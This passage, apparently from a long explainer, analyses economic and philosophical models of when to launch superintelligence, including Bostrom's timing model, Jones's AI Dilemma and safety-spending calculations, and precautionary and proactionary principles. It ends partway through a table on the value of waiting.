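| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

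(The original table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* spotted the mistake, and the formula confirms it.)

If safety does not improve, waiting achieves nothing, and the limit is the same 97 per cent as before. Waits are also short when progress is very fast, because the safety work is soon done. The longest waits come when the risk is very high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for.

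The exact launch date has little effect on life expectancy when the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent. Launching immediately gives 1,120 years, and waiting the ideal eight months adds less than one year. Waiting five years gives 1,094 years, 2 per cent below the best possible result, and cuts the risk to 12 per cent. Someone who accepts all of the model's assumptions therefore has little to lose from a few years of extra caution. Delay matters more when the risk starts at 50 per cent. Waiting 9.4 years then raises life expectancy from 700 to 910 years, although by the model's death rate a fifth of the people alive today would die before the launch.

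### Discounting, better lives and aversion to risk

Bostrom then changes the assumptions about what people want. The table adds these changes one after another, assuming that risk falls by 10 per cent each year.

| Assumptions | Wait if risk is 20% today | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
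| Life after the launch is also twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours caution because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for only 33 years and one of 40 years counts for 18, so the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97 to 44 per cent. This modest pure time preference weakens the case for launching more than any of his other changes to what people value.

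A better life after the launch has the opposite effect, but only up to a point. However good that life would be, people would still want to live to see a launch succeed, so they would weigh the risk of dying first against the risk that the launch fails. With 3 per cent discounting and a launch risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, launching never makes sense while the risk is above 34 per cent. If life after the launch would be sufficiently better than life before it, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

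To model risk aversion, he uses a standard formula in which the value of a life grows with the number of (discounted, quality-adjusted) years raised to the power 0.74, so twice as many years are worth 1.67 times as much. He takes the exponent from research on how people value the length of their lives. A person with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, but would accept it if winning multiplied those years by 2.6. Many people would surely refuse that too, so the model may understate how cautious they are. Even with this risk aversion, the chance of extinction at the moment of launch is 18 to 21 per cent in the three cases in the table.

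### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with their work. He assumes that risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after that point, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for the following five years, and 2 per cent a year after that. The first 1.3 years would cut the risk by nearly half, which would take about six years at a steady 10 per cent a year.

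This favours a pause at the end. Suppose the system is five years away and risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then. The best pause before deploying it is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent and three years if it is 80 per cent. If people can also shorten the first stage, skipping it is sometimes best. With a 20 per cent risk today, they would do best to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then taking care over deploying it.

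The ordering makes sense if research on the finished system really is much more productive. The lengths of the pauses are less well supported. His main table for this model recommends a pause in 44 of 56 cases, and 32 of those pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. He assumes that progress slows down at these points, so that assumption largely determines the recommended lengths. He also assumes that the only harm from rushing the first stage is the loss of the safety research that would have taken place during it. If haste made developers careless or left governments unprepared, the case for a swift approach would be weaker.

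In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. It has one of seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely at first. Developers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another 20 per cent, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch after enough good results and keep working after bad ones, rather than set a date in advance. If the system is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. In some other cases it shortens the pause, because good results make a longer wait unnecessary. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to hold off launching after a bad result.

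Timing a pause for the last stage is dangerous. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who also relays the case for pausing late in *Import AI 445*, suggests there that critics might compare the strategy to catching a falling knife, because acting too early or too late ends badly. Competition makes the timing harder. Bostrom most favors a leading developer using up its lead to take extra precautions, but he puts present leads at a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would probably need an agreement between rivals or action by governments.

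Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. It might push the work towards less careful countries or secret military projects. Better chips and algorithms might accumulate during the pause, causing a sudden leap in AI when it ended. A temporary halt might also become a permanent ban. A commenter objected that several of these are ways a pause could fail, not costs of a successful one. That is true, but people deciding whether to attempt a pause have to consider both. Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

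### Using the actual death rate

In the timing model, Bostrom converts a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant yearly death risk of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, or about 560,000 a day, more than three times the 170,000 a day he gives in his introduction. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, so fewer people die in the next few years than a constant rate implies, and more die later.

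The difference affects when to launch, because the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it. It does not affect the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on life expectancy. The paper's appendices keep the rate at 1 in 40. Bostrom later tries rates of 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,400 for the period after a capable system exists, but he never uses the actual rate.

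The figures in the next table are therefore a new calculation, not his. It keeps his formula, with a 10 per cent yearly cut in risk, and changes only the death rate. At a death rate of 0.76 per cent a year, P* falls from 18.6 to 6.1 per cent.

| Yearly death rate | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk is 20% today | Wait if risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's assumption) | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
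| 0.76% (actual rate) | 6.1% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 1% | 8.0% | 8.6 years | 17 years |

The last row allows for ageing. People alive today would grow older during the wait, so a larger share of them would die each year. The formula uses the death rate at the time of the launch, which might by then be nearer 1 per cent. With a 20 per cent risk today, the wait is roughly a decade with or without this adjustment.

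The answer changes so much because it depends on how many people are assumed to die during a year of waiting. With a 20 per cent risk, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points, which saves about 160 million lives in expectation. That is slightly fewer than the 205 million deaths a year in Bostrom's model, although his formula also gives some weight to the time people live while they wait and to the chance that the launch would have failed anyway. It is far more than the 62 million people who actually die each year.

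The correction is smaller under some of his other assumptions. If life after the launch were twice as good and people discounted the future at 3 per cent a year, using the actual death rate would lengthen the wait from nothing to 2.4 years when the risk is 20 per cent, and from 6.7 to 11 years when it is 50 per cent. People would then have reason to hurry for the sake of a better life as well as to avoid death.

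The interests of young and old also conflict, which averages hide. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring, so for now they lose almost nothing by waiting while the risk falls. By the same formula, someone with a 6 per cent chance of dying each year should want to launch as soon as the risk is below 36 per cent. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

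He considers the view that a life of about 70 years is complete and that further years add little. This view would favour the young and a later launch. He rejects it, arguing that old age is unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which he assumes superintelligence would remove. Even now, old people often want to go on living. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

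### People who do not exist yet

Much of the criticism concerns the person-affecting view. Surgery risks only the patient's life, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence would also kill people who had refused the risk and prevent all later generations from living. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had.

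Another commenter pointed to a footnote in the paper where Bostrom writes that the risk can also represent the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. In the simple model, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is therefore no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would find the second plan horrifying, yet it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that his simple model leaves out fairness and much else, and that there may be moral reasons to treat a deliberate killing lottery differently from letting technology advance. Those reasons might explain why the second plan is worse in one respect, but they do not make the first attractive.

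Jan Kulveit objected more precisely that existing people want things that a count of life-years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view can include all these wishes because the people who have them are alive. Bostrom responds to the point about children that concern for the young favours waiting while concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He left the wish for humanity's survival to possible future work, although including it could easily change the result.

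Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the view was correct or that he endorsed it all things considered. He was working out what follows from one part of a more complicated ethics. He also thought that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. His critic agreed that governments don't give everyone equal weight, but said that practically any politician would consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to have a happy life.

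Giving future people much less than equal weight is enough to change the timing. A commenter worked out how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk of extinction started at 20 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would then be about 6 per cent instead of 19, and they could still expect to live about 1,000 years. If they were willing to give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's main table.

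An earlier model by Binder, from 2021, counts only the survival of humanity. As Bostrom describes it, the model weighs the state risk of waiting against the transition risk of launching superintelligence. If h is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the risk at which to launch is

P* = h / (h + r)

This is almost the same formula, with the death of humanity in place of the death of an individual. If h is 0.1 per cent and safety work cuts the risk of a launch by 10 per cent a year, P* is about 0.9 per cent. A launch that carries a 20 per cent risk today should then wait 29 years. This is much longer than eight months because an individual is far more likely to die in a given year than a species is to go extinct.

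Binder concluded from this that sharing a new safety technique could backfire, because people who care mainly about their own survival will launch at a higher risk than is best for humanity. Suppose the technique lowered the risk from 30 to 10 per cent. By Bostrom's formula, with its high death rate, someone who wanted to live as long as possible would now launch immediately, while someone who wanted humanity to survive would keep working on safety for another two decades.

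### Longer lives by other means

The models also assume that superintelligence is the only way to escape an early death. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom analyses the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does think that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, since most people would live to see it anyway.

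Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow, and that new treatments might be too expensive to reach most people. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to pause late. Commenters also suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone signs up.

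Including this possibility in his simplest model lowers the acceptable risk. Suppose medicine were certain to achieve the same 1,400-year life expectancy in 30 years without superintelligence. At the model's death rate, 47 per cent of people would survive until then, and average life expectancy would be about 680 years even if nobody ever launched superintelligence. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would fall from 97 to 51 per cent. If the chance of this breakthrough were only one in five, the limit would be 88 per cent. A small chance of longer life by other means therefore leaves a strong case for launching superintelligence eventually, but a good chance makes hurrying much less reasonable.

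The benefits of superintelligence are uncertain as well. Bostrom told a commenter that he chose the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. A much larger number would hardly affect the timing, because even with endless life P* rises only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. A smaller number would matter more. If a successful launch gave people 100 more years instead of 1,400, a 20 per cent risk would justify waiting about five years, even at his high death rate.

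Several commenters doubted that everyone would benefit. If only one person in ten received the treatments and the rest still had 40 years left, a launch would raise average life expectancy only if the risk was below 77 per cent. If one person in a hundred received them, the limit would be 25 per cent. For people who did not receive them, any risk would be a pure loss. Others warned that AI might leave people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it, which could be worse than dying. The models count a failed launch as zero further years of life, so they cannot represent an outcome worse than death. They also leave out the chance that some people would survive a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with people's interests). Bostrom mentions that this chance could make the tolerable risk of misalignment even higher than his figures suggest.

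## How much extinction risk is extra wealth worth?

For people who already live well, extra wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction, usually a few per cent, even if the wealth is unlimited. Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence rested mainly on longer lives, but the economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what AI would be worth if it mostly made people richer. His answer depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, and it changes greatly if AI also helps them live longer.

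### What another dollar is worth

Jones imagines a planner who chooses for everybody. The planner gives each year of a person's life a score, its *utility*, which depends on how much that person consumes. Death scores zero. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, the score is

u(c) = ū − c^(1−γ) / (γ − 1)

or ū + ln c when γ is exactly 1 (*logarithmic utility*). As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists call it the *coefficient of relative risk aversion*, because it also determines how much people dislike gambling with what they have. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death. Jones bases it on the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000, so a year of life today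 scores 6.

| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Largest share people would stake on a coin flip to double their consumption | Score today | Score with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 6 | no limit |
| 2 | 1/4 | 33% | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 24% | 6 | 6.5 |

When γ is above 1, utility is *bounded* and approaches a ceiling of ū as people get richer. With γ at 2, infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now.

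### The break-even risk

Suppose that launching the AI has a probability δ of killing everyone at once. The launch is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U_with is greater than U_without, where U is total welfare over all future years. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − U_without / U_with

Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. He counts welfare for 2 per cent less with each year that passes, half of it because of those deaths and half because of time preference, after allowing for births. If γ is 2, the score is 7 − 1/c. A steady score of 7 adds up to 7/0.02, and the shortfall of 1/c shrinks as fast as consumption grows:

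U_without = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

U_with = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The second line assumes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent.

The table gives Jones's cutoffs for other cases. The row for γ = 1.5, which is close to many estimates, is a new calculation using his formula.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
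|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

(In a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones summarised the cutoffs for γ of 2 and 3 as 2 per cent or less. That is right only for 3.)

Infinite consumption adds little because growth of 10 per cent a year soon brings people close to the upper limit on welfare. In the worked example, replacing that growth with infinite consumption raises total welfare from 341.7 to 350. Jones remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television; rich people are short of time to enjoy what they have.

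The value of longer life has no such ceiling, since a second century of good years is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting. Halving the death rate in the model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and total welfare to 458. Even if extra wealth were worth nothing, the longer life would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction (1 − 1.5/2), because future welfare would be discounted at 1.5 per cent a year instead of 2. Jones describes the two dangers as being in the same units, because a person can die of cancer or be killed by AI and the planner cares only about the total.

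The cutoff, like Bostrom's 97 per cent limit, applies only to a choice between launching AI now and never launching it. Jones accepts that it may be better to wait while the risk is still falling. He also assumes that humanity faces no extinction risk without AI, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise in models of this kind. If AI removed an existing risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the cutoff would rise from 4.9 to 9.6 per cent.

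### How good is life already?

The cutoffs depend heavily on how close present life is to the ceiling. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same kind of utility function but get much lower cutoffs. With γ at 1.5, a discount rate of 3 per cent and AI that raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, their planner would accept a 0.28 per cent risk of immediate extinction. (Their text gives this figure as 0.0028 per cent, but their table gives 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.) With the same growth and discount rates, Jones's scale gives a cutoff of about 16 per cent.

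Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. On that scale, even enormous wealth is hardly worth any risk, because life today is already 99.5 per cent as good as it could ever be, a rating few people would give their own lives.

Jones's scale has the opposite fault. With γ at 2, it implies that life is not worth living below a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. With γ at 3, the threshold is about $11,000. More than half the world's people live on less than $5,700, and most of them would surely disagree that they would be better off dead. The formula fits people near the American average but is a poor guide to what humanity as a whole should risk.

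New products may also raise the ceiling on utility. In a talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists might find that people gain less and less from each extra horse and conclude that utility has a limit, although later inventions such as antibiotics could make life much better. If AI brought infinite consumption and new products that doubled the ceiling from 7 to 14, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 54 per cent instead of 7 per cent. The benefit from new kinds of goods is therefore at least as important as γ, and much harder to measure.

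### Running the AI for a limited time

Jones's simpler model lets the planner switch the AI on for a chosen number of years. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of use is worthwhile as long as the extra growth, g, is greater than the expected loss of life, δ × v, so the planner should stop when

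v = g / δ

Here that means stopping when v reaches 10. Today v is 6, and it rises as people get richer, which is also why wealth might lead societies to spend more on safety. With logarithmic utility, v rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before the planner stops. That takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33 per cent, the source of Jones's best-known figure of one in three. With γ at 2, v is 7c − 1, and the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner never switches the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

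Poorer people would accept more risk than richer people. By the same formula, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2 per cent, that person would want to run the AI for more than five years and accept a total risk of 10 per cent, while the average American would refuse to run it. Someone who consumes twice the average would refuse even at a yearly risk of 1 per cent. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024) quotes Jones's explanation that an extra thousand dollars means much more to a poor person. But extinction would kill everyone, so people cannot each choose their own level of risk.

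The simple model leaves out growth from other sources. Tom Houlden (2024), in a forum post also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year when the AI is off and spreads the risk over the years of use. With nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal length of use falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, the planner no longer uses the AI at all.

### Waiting, and counting later generations

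Houlden also lets the planner pause before using the AI. In his example, the AI brings 30 per cent growth, and the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by about a tenth for each year of waiting. In his original results, the best pause was 5 years in one case and 13 in another, with longer pauses for planners who discount the future less. But he found no reason to pause if γ was 2 or more, which was odd because planners with a high γ gain least from hurrying.

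In August 2025 he reported a mistake in his code, which had settled on the best of the nearby options and missed better ones further away. The corrected results include pauses in cases where the original had none. With γ at 2 and a discount rate of 2 per cent, a calculation from his assumptions gives a pause of roughly 14 years, after which the planner runs the AI for about six. This changes his conclusion considerably, since cautious planners now have reason to wait too. However, he assumes that safety improves simply because time passes, and he warns that a pause would need investment in safety research for that to happen.

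Jones's main model does include people born later, but gives them little weight. At his discount rate, the welfare of everybody alive 300 years from now counts for about 1/400 as much as that of everybody alive today. Discounting can produce bizarre results. At the 3 per cent rate described above, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept AI that was certain to end humanity, as long as it took at least 196 years to do so.

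A lower discount rate reduces the extinction risk worth accepting for extra wealth, because the future that would be lost counts for more. When Jones lowers the yearly discount rate from 2 to 0.55 per cent, the highest risk worth accepting for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent at γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent at γ = 3. This cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate does.

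If the AI also halves the death rate, however, the cutoff rises to 91 per cent. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster for ever, and after 1,000 years it is about 150 times as large as it would otherwise be. If he fixes the number of births instead, doubling everyone's lifespan only doubles the population, and a planner who does not discount at all would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

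These figures alone are not a reason to hurry. In the example with the 91 per cent cutoff, delaying the longer lives by ten years would reduce their value by about 5 per cent, so a planner who expected the risk to fall by more than five percentage points in that time would wait.

### Paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build the AI and asks how much safety is worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head ($85,000). He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent.

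In Jones's model, humanity faces a one-off 1 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now. Half of that risk cannot be removed. Spending a year's GDP on safety eliminates half of the removable risk, and each further year's GDP halves what is left of it. He calculates that the best plan is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the total risk to 0.67 per cent.

Since most of these inputs are guesses, he repeats the calculation 10 million times with different values. On average, the best amount to spend is 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. Spending at least 1 per cent is best in 65 per cent of the runs, and spending nothing is best in a third of them, where the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. These estimates exclude future generations. If the planner also values one future generation as large as the present population, the main estimate rises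 from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

These percentages are too high by the paper's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at that valuation. The error arises because the formula includes the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. With the full cost included, the best amount to spend in the main example is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent. Many experts think it is that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At 5 per cent, the best amount under the corrected formula is about 8 per cent of GDP a year.

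A smaller budget is easier to defend. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, but Jones has also suggested $100 billion. That is about $300 for each American, so it would pay for itself if a year's spending cut each person's chance of being killed by AI by one in 33,000. This requirement is much easier to meet than the one for 8 per cent of GDP, because the first billions spent on a neglected problem probably achieve more than the model assumes.

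### One planner and one extinction

A few company heads and politicians might make this decision, but no single planner will. Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people have an unusually low aversion to existential risk. This could matter a lot, because in the table of cutoffs someone with nearly logarithmic utility would accept a risk 18 times as high as someone with γ at 3. Competition makes the problem worse. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to race whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they slowed down. He suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research, which would make the companies pay for some of the danger they create.

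Jones also points out that his planner, like Bostrom's simple model, treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction the same as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, although only extinction rules out recovery. Growiec and Prettner develop this point in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), finding that reproduction can partly make up for individual deaths but never for extinction.

Counting extinction as worse than the deaths it causes lowers the cutoffs. If it is twice as bad, every cutoff in the table halves. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) instead applies diminishing returns to population size, so that the gain from doubling the number of people is much smaller than the loss from losing everyone. In an example where AI brings infinite consumption and doubles population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the acceptable risk falls from 52 to 8 per cent. On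 the strict person-affecting view, the correction disappears because extinction is no worse than the deaths it causes.

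## When does precaution justify delay?

Precaution justifies delay when a mistake would be permanent, we are likely to learn whether a technology is safe by waiting, and the delay would do less harm than the mistakes it would prevent. Jones and Bostrom could calculate how much risk to accept because they assumed a probability of extinction. Nobody can measure that probability, and informed people disagree widely about it. Precautionary principles are meant for such cases, but the best-known versions either give very little guidance or rule out too much.

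### Deciding without probabilities

Decision theorists speak of *risk* when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette, and of *uncertainty* when people know only the outcomes. Calculating expected value requires probabilities, so it works only under risk.

Suppose a new technology is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is not, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Never using it is worth 0. If there is a 5 per cent chance that it is unsafe, the expected value of using it is

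0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

If the chance is 15 per cent, the expected value is −65. The break-even point is 9.1 per cent, so experts whose estimates range from 1 to 50 per cent will disagree about what to do even if they agree about everything else.

Averaging different estimates of a risk still produces a guess if the estimates themselves are guesses. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating every decision as if its odds were known, as they are in a casino, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*.

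Some decision rules don't use probabilities. *Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, that is never using the technology, even if the chance of harm were one in a trillion. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option with the smallest possible shortfall, in the worst case, from what would have been the best choice in hindsight. Using an unsafe technology falls short by 1,000 and forgoing a safe one by only 100, so the choice is again never to use it. Unlike maximin, minimax regret would favour using the technology if the benefit were greater than 1,000.

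People can also be cautious when they know the odds. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak argues that a wish to avoid risk supports precaution better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. One way to model risk avoidance is to square the probability of the better outcome, which gives the worse one extra weight. The 95 per cent chance of safety then counts as about 90 per cent, and the value of using the technology falls from 45 to −7.

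### Weak and strong precaution

The most widely quoted weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments may not postpone cost-effective measures to prevent serious or irreversible environmental harm merely because the science is unsettled. They may still decide that a measure costs too much.

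*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that the threat from AI meets the threshold in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration because so many leading experts are worried about it. The paper compares these experts to the small island states in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, which feared that conclusive proof of the danger would come only when climate change killed them. The comparison is a good reason not to wait for proof. But Principle 15 concerns the environment and requires measures to be cost-effective. Applied to AI, it clearly supports inexpensive precautions such as testing, but not necessarily a long pause, because people disagree about how much would be lost by pausing.

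Strong versions of the precautionary principle go further. In 1998, scientists, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin declared that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Who bears that burden affects how much evidence exists, because if a product counts as safe until somebody shows otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for problems.

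### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the principle but calls it a truism. He grants that it has some use, since nearly a fifth of Americans in one survey opposed any costly action on global warming until scientists were sure it was a problem. He argues against the strong version, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

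He objects that this forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on a new drug protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. Similarly, a company could not prove that launching superintelligence was safe, but a government could not prove that banning it was either, because the ban might prolong the risk of nuclear war or prevent cures for fatal diseases.

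Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they worry about the harm a new technology might do and forget the harm it might prevent. They also tend to assume that nature is benign. Governments are selective too. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease.

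Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. They argue that most formulations apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that in many of them governments had not regulated at all. In most of the others the rules were mild, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin, but delays in acting on real hazards often did serious and lasting harm.

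This record is a good reason for more caution about pollutants and food additives. It is a weaker reason for caution about a technology that might stop ageing, because delay could do far more harm. In their reply, the defenders also concede Sunstein's main point, that people have to compare the dangers on both sides.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle by limiting its scope. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he proposes using maximin only when four conditions hold:

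1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Buying insurance is his everyday example. A homeowner gives up a premium, which matters little, to avoid ruin after a fire.

Superintelligence meets the third condition, since few outcomes are less acceptable than extinction. It probably also meets the fourth. The philosopher Hopster notes that scholars of precaution agree on excluding far-fetched fantasies, but the median AI researcher in a large survey put the danger at 5 or 10 per cent, which makes it hard to dismiss as a fantasy. Those estimates are too speculative to count as reliable probabilities, so the first condition arguably holds too.

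The second condition is the main difficulty. It is plausible for well-off people who would gain only wealth, since in most of Jones's examples more wealth would improve their lives only a little. It is much less plausible for the poor, and it fails for an 80-year-old who will die within a few years without a successful launch. On the total view, it fails badly for a permanent ban, which might give up nearly all the value the future could contain.

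A delay of a few years fits the condition in Gardiner's principle better than a permanent ban does, because most people would still get most of the benefit. The principle therefore supports a short delay much more strongly.

The cautious option also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and waiting cannot do that because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone during the delay. If extinction is the worst outcome of both options, maximin ranks them equally. People then have to compare, at least roughly, how likely extinction is under each option, but under Gardiner's first condition, people lack those probabilities.

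*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single principle of precaution and argues that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions better.

### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More proposed an opposing rule in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). It starts from people's freedom to innovate, which he considers highly valuable and perhaps critical to humanity. He asks anyone who wants to restrict a technology to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, and to choose measures in proportion to the probability and size of the effects. Econlib (2007) stresses that prevented progress is as real a loss as visible damage, even though nobody sees it.

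More's rule corrects the bias that Sunstein describes, but it resembles ordinary cost–benefit analysis and so depends on the same disputed probabilities. The rule also prioritizes more certain threats over less certain ones, and irreversible effects over temporary ones. These priorities conflict for AI because deaths from disease are certain, while extinction from AI is uncertain but irreversible.

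More's rule and the precautionary principle also suit different ways of learning. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) contrasts people who want to act and fix problems along the way with people who want to solve the problems before acting. The first approach has worked well in aviation, where investigators study each crash and engineers change the designs. It cannot work for a mistake that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

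### The value of waiting

Economists have a more exact argument for delay, which doesn't assume that people dislike risk. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of a project. For example, a government that waits to clear a rainforest can still clear it later if it proves to be of little value, but a government that clears it now can't restore it if it proves valuable. Waiting therefore has an extra benefit, called the *quasi-option value*, as long as better information may arrive.

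In the earlier example, the technology has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. Suppose that a perfect safety test will be ready later and that waiting for it reduces the benefit by 10 per cent.

| Choice | If safe | If unsafe | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 | 1,000 |
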